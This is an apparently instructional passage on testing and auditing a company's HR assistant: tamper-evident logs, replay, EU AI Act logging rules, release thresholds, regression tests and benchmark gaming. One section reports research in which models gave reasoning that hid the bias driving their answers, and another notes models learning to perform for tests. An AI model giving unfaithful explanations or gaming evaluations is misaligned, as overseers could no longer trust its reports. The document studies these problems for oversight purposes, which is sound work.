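| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody edited or deleted record 2 | Detected | Detected |
| Somebody deleted record 3, the last one | Missed | Detected |
| Somebody edited record 2 and recalculated all later hashes | Missed | Detected |
| The software never recorded the booking | Missed | Missed |
| The software recorded a false entry | Missed | Missed |

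A cut at the end of the log leaves a valid, shorter chain, so checking the chain can't rule out truncation, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it does. An auditor with an outside copy can notice the cut. But the copy protects only the records it contains, so a nightly copy leaves the current day's records exposed.

No version of the method can reveal an event that the software never recorded, because the calculation uses only the records in the log. If the assistant books two days off without writing a record, the next event becomes record 3, its hash follows correctly from record 2, and every check passes. Numbering the records doesn't help, because the software assigns a number only when it writes a record. Integrity and coverage therefore need separate tests, and a vendor's claim that its log is "tamper-evident" is not evidence of coverage.

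The tester can check the verification software by making each of the first three changes to a copy of the log. Processing time and storage are rarely reasons to leave the chain out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites measurements of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. If the staff assistant handles 10,000 requests a year with ten events each, a year's records would take up about 50 megabytes, plus the stored text.

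### Asking an outsider to explain a case

A log can pass all these tests and still be useless to an investigator, for instance if only the development team understands the field names. A reconstruction exercise tests whether an outsider can explain a case from the records alone. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes auditability as the ability to establish what an agent did, check whether it followed policy and work out who was responsible, so the exercise should cover all three.

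The tester picks 20 cases with known explanations, some of them with planted faults. In one, the index holds an outdated policy. In another, a developer changed the prompt at noon, and in a third the assistant booked the same day twice. Somebody from another department, who may not talk to the developers, answers six questions about each case:

- Who made the request, and what were they allowed to read?
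- Which document versions reached the model?
- What did the access rules withhold, and why?
- What did the assistant change, and who approved it?
- Did anything break company policy?
- If something went wrong, which component or person should the company look at first?

Suppose that of the 120 answers, 102 are right, 12 are "can't tell" and six are wrong. The 12 result from missing information, which the company can add. The six wrong answers are more worrying, because in a real investigation they could lead the company to blame the wrong person or repair the wrong component. Mismatched clocks are a common cause. If the assistant's log uses local time and the leave system uses universal time, a booking in summer can appear to come before its approval.

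*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't show how people delegated work to the system or supervised it. The staff assistant's record shows that employee 3051 approved the booking, but not whether the employee read the dates. Logging when the approval screen appeared would help a little. An approval after one second suggests that the person didn't read the screen, though a 30-second delay doesn't prove that they did.

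Little published evidence shows that audit trails help investigators. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that records training, deployment and approvals in a hash chain, which shows that such a log is practical. They did not test whether an auditor could solve a case with it, and they leave studies of how auditors and regulators use these records to future work. The company would learn more from its own exercise with 20 cases.

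### Why running the request again may not reproduce the answer

An investigator who wants to ask the assistant the recorded question again should send the recorded context to the recorded model version, if the provider still offers it. They should not use the live system, because its documents, prompt and model may have changed since November.

Even that may give a different answer. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. The runs produced 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the 103rd.

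The variation came from the other requests on the server. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, that difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

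Developers can solve this engineering problem. All 1,000 answers were identical when the software did the arithmetic in the same order for any batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore treats exact reproduction as achievable for large models, though they run somewhat slower. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* warns that a replay is valid only with the same chips and the same software version. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what an operator would have to record, including the numerical precision, the state of the cache and the rules for forming batches. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't see or control these.

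For most companies, storing the answer is simpler than reproducing it. Replaying a run is still useful for finding causes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) changes one step of a recorded run, replays the rest and checks whether the outcome changes. It also reports how often replays match the original action, since they may not.

Suppose the November record shows that both the 2024 and the 2026 leave policies were in the context, and the assistant gave the 2024 figure. The investigator replays the unchanged context 20 times and gets the 2024 figure 14 times. With the 2024 policy removed, that figure appears only once in 20 replays. This is good evidence that the 2024 policy contributed to the error.

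### What a model's stated reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not accurately explain how they reached the answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of agents to log this reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information.

The text is worth keeping, but it records what the model wrote, which may differ from what caused the answer. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language models don't always say what they think*. In one experiment, the right answer to every example question was option A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with arguments that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

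The staff assistant's reasoning might include the sentence "The 2026 policy allows ten days, so the answer is ten." The investigator can use that sentence to choose what to remove in a replay, but, like a citation, it doesn't prove that the model used the policy.

The audit log is similarly limited. Ojewale and colleagues say that it establishes the order of events but not that one caused another. If a developer changed the prompt at noon, the index was updated at 12:03, and wrong answers began at 12:05, either change could be the cause.

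### What EU law requires, and from when

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires *high-risk* systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This legal category includes some uses in employment, education and credit assessment. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It doesn't specify which events other high-risk systems must log, and it doesn't require a hash chain.

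The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, to keep logs under their control for at least six months. According to the European Commission's page on *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use a system, must do the same unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

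None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

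An assistant that looks up leave rules and files requests is probably not high-risk, but it probably would be if HR began using it to help decide promotions or dismissals. The company should therefore decide now what to log, because it can't go back and log past events.

### Standards for what to write down

Technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open, but they are unfinished. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, describes common capabilities and requirements for logs, along with a model of the information they contain. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage.

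A European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international work and is meant to let companies that follow it be presumed to comply with the Act. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page lists 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. If that date holds, companies will have about six months before the first deadline.

Software teams more often use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names and formats for monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, tool calls and agents. Version 1.40 added a record for retrieval, according to Greptime (2026). In June 2026 the project moved these conventions to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that in August their status was still "Development" and the repository had no official release.

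The company can use the OpenTelemetry names now if it stores the version with each record, since the names may change. It should also check whether its monitoring tool keeps every request. Such tools often keep only a sample, which is enough to measure speed but would fail the coverage test.

### How long to keep what people asked

The record that best supports an investigation also reveals the most about staff. A request for carer's leave suggests that a relative is ill. Someone who asks how to raise a grievance may be about to raise one, and a manager with access to the log could find out before they do. The log also contains restricted documents. When an HR officer asks about a case file, the file's text enters the model's context and is logged, so anyone who can read the log can read the file. The tester should include the log in the permission tests and use an employee account to search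 it for the HR canary.

Detailed records can also create legal work. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports a law firm's warning that if the records show Copilot opened certain files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files, even if Copilot opened them only briefly.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata instead of raw text where possible, removing sensitive content, and recording who looks at the log. OpenTelemetry's guidance requires tools that capture prompts to let users turn this off. But without the text, an investigator can't see what the model received or what the employee read. The investigator can use a hash of the answer to confirm that a copy is genuine, but not to recover the wording.

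The company can store the chained record and the full text separately and keep them for different periods. The record holds identities, document versions, decisions and hashes, while the full text is in an encrypted store with stricter access. *aiAuthZ* works this way. After a set period, it erases the encrypted text but keeps the row, and the chain still verifies because its hashes never covered the encrypted text. If the text is short, such as a staff number, somebody can still recover it by hashing every possibility and seeing which one matches. To prevent this, the company needs to add a secret random value before hashing and delete it together with the text.

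Suppose the company keeps the full text for six months and the chained records for two years, but keeps the text for open complaints until they are settled. If an employee complains in March about an answer from November, the six months haven't passed, so the investigator can read the exact context. If the employee waits until July, the investigator can still see who asked, which policy version reached the model, what the access check refused and which days the assistant booked. The answer's wording is gone, unless the employee kept a copy. For questions about leave, that loss seems acceptable because it avoids storing two years of people's family and health problems. A bank that uses an assistant for mortgage advice may need to keep the text much longer, because customers may discover the harm only years later.

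## Deciding on release and testing again after every change

The company now has results for all six statements, which cover retrieval, permissions, citations, abstention, safe failure and audit records. Somebody has to decide from these results whether staff may use the assistant, and revisit that decision whenever the model, the documents or the rules change.

### Why the six results have no useful average

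Suppose version A scores 99% on five of the six properties but 90% on permissions, because forbidden text enters the context for six of the 60 forbidden questions. Version B scores 100% on permissions and 95% on everything else. The averages are 97.5% for A and 95.8% for B, so A ranks first even though it leaks. An average counts a percentage point the same for every property, but better search results don't help an employee whose disciplinary file a colleague has read. Giving permissions more weight only changes how much good retrieval it takes to offset a leak.

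Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, grades each task in its legal benchmark as a whole instead of averaging scores. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a sample task in which an agent reviews the contracts in a $458 million acquisition and drafts a memo. The agent gets credit only if it meets all 57 criteria in the marking scheme.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks of this kind and also gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every criterion. A material hallucination is an error that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor errors don't affect the score.

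| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |

Muse Spark met the largest share of criteria among the 15 entries listed, yet Astra for Law scored more than twice as high. The hallucination rule probably explains part of the gap, but the published scores don't separate its effect from that of the all-criteria rule. The all-criteria rule is severe by itself, since a model with an independent 96% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria would meet all of them on only about 10% of tasks.

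The company shouldn't require all 600 test questions to pass, because no version would ever reach staff. But some errors should be treated as serious enough to override the overall score. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses a similar rule. According to the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Litmus's default threshold is 95% safe responses to 1,600 prompts, but a single failure on the most serious kinds of case requires investigation whatever the overall score. The company has to define its serious errors before it runs the test. A wrong number of leave days might count as serious and a wrong page number in a citation as minor.

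### A minimum for each property

Each minimum should depend on who would be harmed, whether anyone would notice, and whether the company could undo the damage. For retrieval, where a failure does little harm, the company accepts the observed score, even though the true rate may be slightly lower. For permissions, it requires zero violations and enough test cases to keep the upper bound on the failure rate at 1%, so it has written the extra 240 forbidden questions for that test only.

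| Claim | Result | Uncertainty | Minimum | Decision | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The context includes a passage that answers the question | 461 of 480 (96.0%) | 93.9% to 97.5% | 456 of 480 | Pass | Head of search |
| The context includes no text that the asker may not read | 0 violations in 300 forbidden questions | Failure rate of up to 1.0% | 0 violations, upper bound of 1% | Pass | Data protection officer |
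| The cited source states what the sentence says | 922 of 960 citations (96.0%) | 94.6% to 97.1%, or wider, since one answer's citations are related | 95% | Pass | HR policy manager |
| The assistant declines without evidence and otherwise answers | Declines 114 of 120, answers 436 of 480 | 89.5% to 97.7%, and 87.9% to 93.1% | 114 and 432 | Pass | HR service manager |
| With the permission service down, it reveals no text and files no request | 0 violations in 300 runs | Failure rate of up to 1.0% | 0 violations | Pass | Head of IT operations |
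| The log holds a complete record of every request | 490 of 500 seeded events | The tester chose the mix of events, so this is not a rate for everyday use | 500 of 500 | Fail: answers only, no leave requests | Internal auditor |

The company restricts the release because of the failed row. Of the ten incomplete or missing records, eight concern requests that ended in an error and two concern leave requests. If the assistant crashes while answering a question, the employee gets no answer and there is little to investigate, but a crash during a booking may leave a wrong entry in the leave system and no record of who approved it. The company therefore lets the assistant answer questions but removes its account from the leave system, and employees book leave through the ordinary form. The restriction ends when a new run records all 500 events.

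Each owner needs the authority to stop the release and shouldn't report to the developers. The page should also list the tested versions of the model, prompt, index and rules.

Setting a separate minimum for each test makes a good version more likely to be blocked by chance. If a good assistant had a 5% chance of failing each of six independent tests, it would fail at least one 26% of the time. But rerunning a failed test until it passes will let bad versions through. A repeat run should use new questions, and the page should show both results.

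### When one improvement causes another failure

Raising the assistant's confidence threshold to 75% would reduce its wrong answers, but it would then answer too few questions to meet its minimum. Stricter filters can also hide useful documents. If the company hid every document that names an employee from everybody outside HR, the list of HR contacts would disappear too, and retrieval would fall from 461 to 450, below its minimum. Correcting the labels on the sensitive documents would take longer but wouldn't hide the useful ones. Fuller logs help investigators, but they also store more about employees' families and health.

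A tester should therefore run all six tests again after a change meant to improve the result of one. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives an example from a Singapore programme that paired organisations with outside testers. Testers checked Changi Airport's chatbot for toxic content and also measured its rate of false refusals, meaning the share of refused requests that it should have answered.

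Reporting each measure separately can hide such a trade-off even in a formal system. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes the US Social Security Administration's performance plan, which aims to process initial disability claims in 215 days and promotes automation to reduce the backlog. A separate accuracy goal tracks total over- and underpayments instead of the automated tools' own errors. If a tool sped up processing but made more mistakes on individual claims, those mistakes could go unnoticed.

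Once every result is above its minimum, managers can reasonably favor either more answers or fewer errors. They should write down their choice and the reason for it.

### An assurance case with a missing premise

An *assurance case* is a structured argument from evidence to a claim, laid out so that a reader can challenge each step. Engineers use such arguments for railways and nuclear plants. The company might write this one:

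**Claim:** An employee cannot get text from HR case files through the assistant.

1. The permission software makes the right decision for every role and document. (Evidence: the check of all 60,000 pairs.)
2. Every passage that the search finds goes through that software before it reaches the model. (Evidence: the forbidden questions and the canary documents.)
3. The HR files have the right labels. (Evidence: a review of 300 labels and a search for phrases such as "final written warning".)

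A reviewer looks for a missing premise by assuming that all three are true and trying to describe a case in which the claim is still false. Suppose an HR officer moves to the sales team on Monday. On Tuesday the officer reopens an old conversation in which the assistant quoted a case file, and asks for a summary. The software was right to admit the text at the time, the search has found nothing new, and the label is correct. The claim is still false, because the officer gets the summary after leaving HR.

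The argument needs a fourth premise, that text admitted under old permissions no longer reaches the user. The company's test of withdrawn permissions showed that this is false, since conversation history and long-term memory still produced the planted figure a week later. The permission row passed because none of its 300 questions came from someone who had just lost access. The company now has to clear a person's history and memory when it withdraws their access, or switch both features off until it can. It could also narrow the claim to people whose permissions have never changed, but the narrower claim would be of little use to the owner of the HR files.

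Someone other than its author should check the argument for release for gaps, because a developer who wants to release soon is unlikely to think of cases like the HR officer who moved on Monday.

### Which changes need which tests

*Regression testing* means repeating earlier tests after a change to find out whether something that used to work has stopped working. Running everything after every edit would be slow, so the company can match the tests to the change:

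| Change | Tests to repeat | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | All six, plus a new human-graded sample to check the judge model | The new model guesses more often, or writes in a style that the judge grades differently |
| Prompt | Citations, abstention, safe failure and booking cases | An instruction to be helpful reduces correct abstentions |
| Documents in the index | Retrieval, the permission check on new documents, and the unanswerable questions | A new page answers a question that the test set marks as unanswerable |
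| Search settings or embedding model | Retrieval, permissions, citations and abstention | The search misses passages, or finds forbidden ones that it used to miss |
| Access rules | All role-and-document pairs, forbidden questions, canaries, withdrawn permissions and wrongful denials | A rule written for managers also admits their deputies |
| Tool | Final records, interrupted actions and seeded log events | A renamed field causes the assistant to book the wrong day |
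| Vendor update with unknown contents | A short version of all six, then the full tests if any result moves | Anything |

Some faults appear when nobody has announced a change. Microsoft fixed missing log events in Copilot Studio, but within weeks two types of event were missing again. The deploying company should therefore also run the full tests on a schedule, perhaps every quarter. Sending the system the same 50 questions every night could reveal an unannounced model update sooner.

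IMDA suggests that a new version should be at least as safe as the previous one. This is sensible, but small losses can still accumulate. If each of ten updates lowered the retrieval score by half a percentage point, a comparison on 480 questions would probably miss every one of these drops, even though they would total five points. The company should therefore also compare each version with the first one it released.

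These comparisons need the same test method each time. In describing agent tests run jointly with other countries' institutes, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cites an earlier finding that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". When Artificial Analysis added the hallucination check to its legal benchmark, it warned that the new scores were not comparable with the old ones. If the company replaces its judge model, it should regrade the previous version's answers with the new judge before comparing the two versions.

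### Releasing in stages and watching for drift

In a staged release, a small group uses the assistant first, and the company expands access only if the results meet conditions it set beforehand. Suppose 50 volunteers ask 600 questions in two weeks. A fault that affects one question in 1,000 has only a 45% chance of appearing. The main benefit is therefore limiting the harm from a fault to 50 people instead of the whole staff. Volunteers may also be more patient and better at writing questions than their colleagues, so the company should choose the next group at random. It should practise returning to the previous version before the first stage begins.

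After the release, HR can review a random sample of answers as well as the ones that people complain about. Suppose 5% of answers are normally wrong and HR reviews 100 a month. An alarm set at ten errors a month would go off by chance about once every three years. If the true error rate doubled to 10%, the alarm would have a 55% chance of going off in the first month and an 80% chance by the end of the second. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

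*Drift* is a gradual change in the questions, the documents or the system's behaviour that makes earlier test results less representative. Software can monitor for drift by tracking the proportion of questions declined, the proportion of searches that return nothing and the age of the index. A jump in these figures may have an ordinary cause, such as staff asking more about leave every January. Other alarms should stop the assistant at once, for example when a canary from the HR files appears in an employee's context.

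Monitoring can also break without anybody noticing, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that the same is true of the software that runs evaluations. The company can test its monitoring by planting a known failure each week and confirming that the alarm goes off.

### What testers do in practice

Singapore's pilot, which began in February 2025, matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. Twelve of the applications were for internal users, like the staff assistant. Most testers used a few hundred cases, and many projects took the organisation and the tester a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Thirteen of the 17 organisations had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. Most tested for inaccuracy, but very few tested for inappropriate disclosure of data. The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the report shows how people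 test but not how well the applications work.

Some of the tests covered an application's intermediate steps as well as its final output. Changi General Hospital uses a model to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up. Its tester compared the final summary with an expert's, checked the extracted facts separately, and used ordinary code to work out what the medical guideline would recommend from those facts. According to the report, a single item, such as the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, can be a "deal-breaker" that invalidates the score of an otherwise good summary.

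In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrongly says that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. That many prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

The pilot led to a permanent programme, which started in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme has supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors. The foundation tells applicants that testing takes up to three months and does not lead to regulatory approval. IMDA's guidance, which draws on the pilot, reached version 1.0 in January 2026. It is voluntary, and each organisation sets its own thresholds. It covers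 inaccuracy, bias, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts, so the staff assistant's owners would have to add their own tests for outages and logs.

In November 2025, the US agency NIST published a pilot evaluation of seven applications from five organisations. Ho and colleagues report that 51 people attacked the applications and 19 others tried them in realistic use, while experts annotated the results. The groups often disagreed. For one application, the people who tried it in realistic use rated the risk at 5.00 out of 10, while the experts rated it at 3.58. For another, the experts rated the risk at 3.52 and the attackers at 2.24. If a company relied on only one of these groups, its decision on release could depend on which group it chose.

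Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that NIST was continuing this pilot, and they note that its AI centre now concentrates on security risks and foreign models. But NIST still works on testing, and it produced drafts on the subject in 2026.

### What existing US law already supports

Ho and colleagues argue that US agencies can evaluate AI systems continuously without a new law. A 1993 act requires agencies to set goals, measure results and report on them. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires plans for evaluating important programmes. Procurement rules let agencies demand prototypes and inspect what they buy, and White House guidance from 2025 requires AI contracts to support regular monitoring and independent evaluation.

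The article's examples show that this authority has achieved little. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications that affect people's rights, but its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. The Treasury has over 100,000 employees and fewer than five full-time evaluation staff. The most specific AI requirements are the least secure, because they rest on executive guidance that a later administration can withdraw. A lack of staff and independence therefore seems a bigger obstacle than a lack of legal authority. None of these laws binds the invented company, but it can put similar testing rights into its contracts.

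### When a test becomes a target

Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that benchmarks don't capture how models have learned to "perform for the test". Organisations do this too. Under the 1993 act, some agencies learned to set goals they could reliably meet. Homeland Security reported that a system for flagging suspicious travellers and cargo beat its target on every measure, but none covered accuracy or false alarms.

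Companies have a commercial reason to choose easy tests. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that the companies that build AI also help design and market its evaluations. Harvey, for example, sells the kind of tool that its own benchmark measures. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There is no free benchmark*, report that Paxton AI advertised over 94% accuracy on a legal benchmark on which simple word-counting models could score almost perfectly.

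Hidden cases help with one part of this problem. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in its knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience. The correlation was 0.991, and the average scores differed by 0.2 points. If developers had widely trained their models on the public questions, public scores should have been clearly higher than private ones. The averages could still hide one or two models trained this way, and training on similar questions would raise both scores.

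Keeping test questions hidden does not fix a goal that is too easy or irrelevant. A trial with a control group can show whether the system does what the organisation bought it for. Colorado's labour department ran such a trial of an AI tool that helps staff establish the facts in benefit claims. Staff liked the tool, and results were better than historical figures, but the trial did not show that the tool saved time compared with the control group. An organisation that looked only at satisfaction scores would probably have judged the tool a success.

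### Judgement, access and cost

Critics also say that checklists replace judgement with paperwork. Ho and colleagues accept that this happened under the 1993 act, which critics have called a charade, but they argue that the result depends on whether the design includes specific outcomes, independent access, and consequences for vendors that refuse tests or miss the standard. They give little evidence that this approach has worked. The Singapore pilot is somewhat reassuring because human reviewers took part in 13 of the tests and experts helped to choose what to measure. The staff assistant's release page could include a line where any owner may refuse release even if every row passes.

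Vendors can deny access altogether. Ho and colleagues begin with a law school that nearly signed a contract forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. The school had the clause removed in last-minute negotiations, which suggests that buyers should at least ask. Outsiders can also test a product without the vendor's help. *Hallucination-Free?* found that a Thomson Reuters legal research tool hallucinated on 33% of test queries, although the company had marketed it as avoiding hallucinations. Guha and colleagues report that Thomson Reuters then disclosed its own error rate, 10%, for the first time. Nobody outside the company can explain the difference, because its test questions are not public. (Ho is a co-author of all three of these works.)

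However, outside testers usually see only the system's answers, and they need internal access to test permissions and logs. Even in Singapore, where the organisations had volunteered, a lack of detailed records from inside the application was a problem in four cases.

The time needed for testing is a serious obstacle for small organisations. A team of 20 people can't easily spare 100 hours. Shared test sets reduce the work, and IMDA is adding public benchmarks to a free testing toolkit. But IMDA says generic benchmarks cannot cover data leakage, because sensitive data differ in every organisation. A small company would still have to write its own forbidden questions.

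Shared testing teams are another option. One US government office completed more than 120 evaluations for other agencies after 2015, but it no longer exists. Guha and colleagues suggest matching the approach to the budget, with options ranging from government programmes such as NIST's tests of face recognition to industry groups and small academic grants. Singapore plans to accredit testing firms under a scheme that was due to start by the third quarter of 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Accreditation would help buyers find a competent tester but might not lower the price of testing.

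A small organisation can also give the assistant less to do. If it leaves the HR files out of the index and doesn't connect the assistant to the leave system, it doesn't need most of the tests for forbidden documents and wrong bookings. Employees would still have to look up their own records and file their own leave requests.
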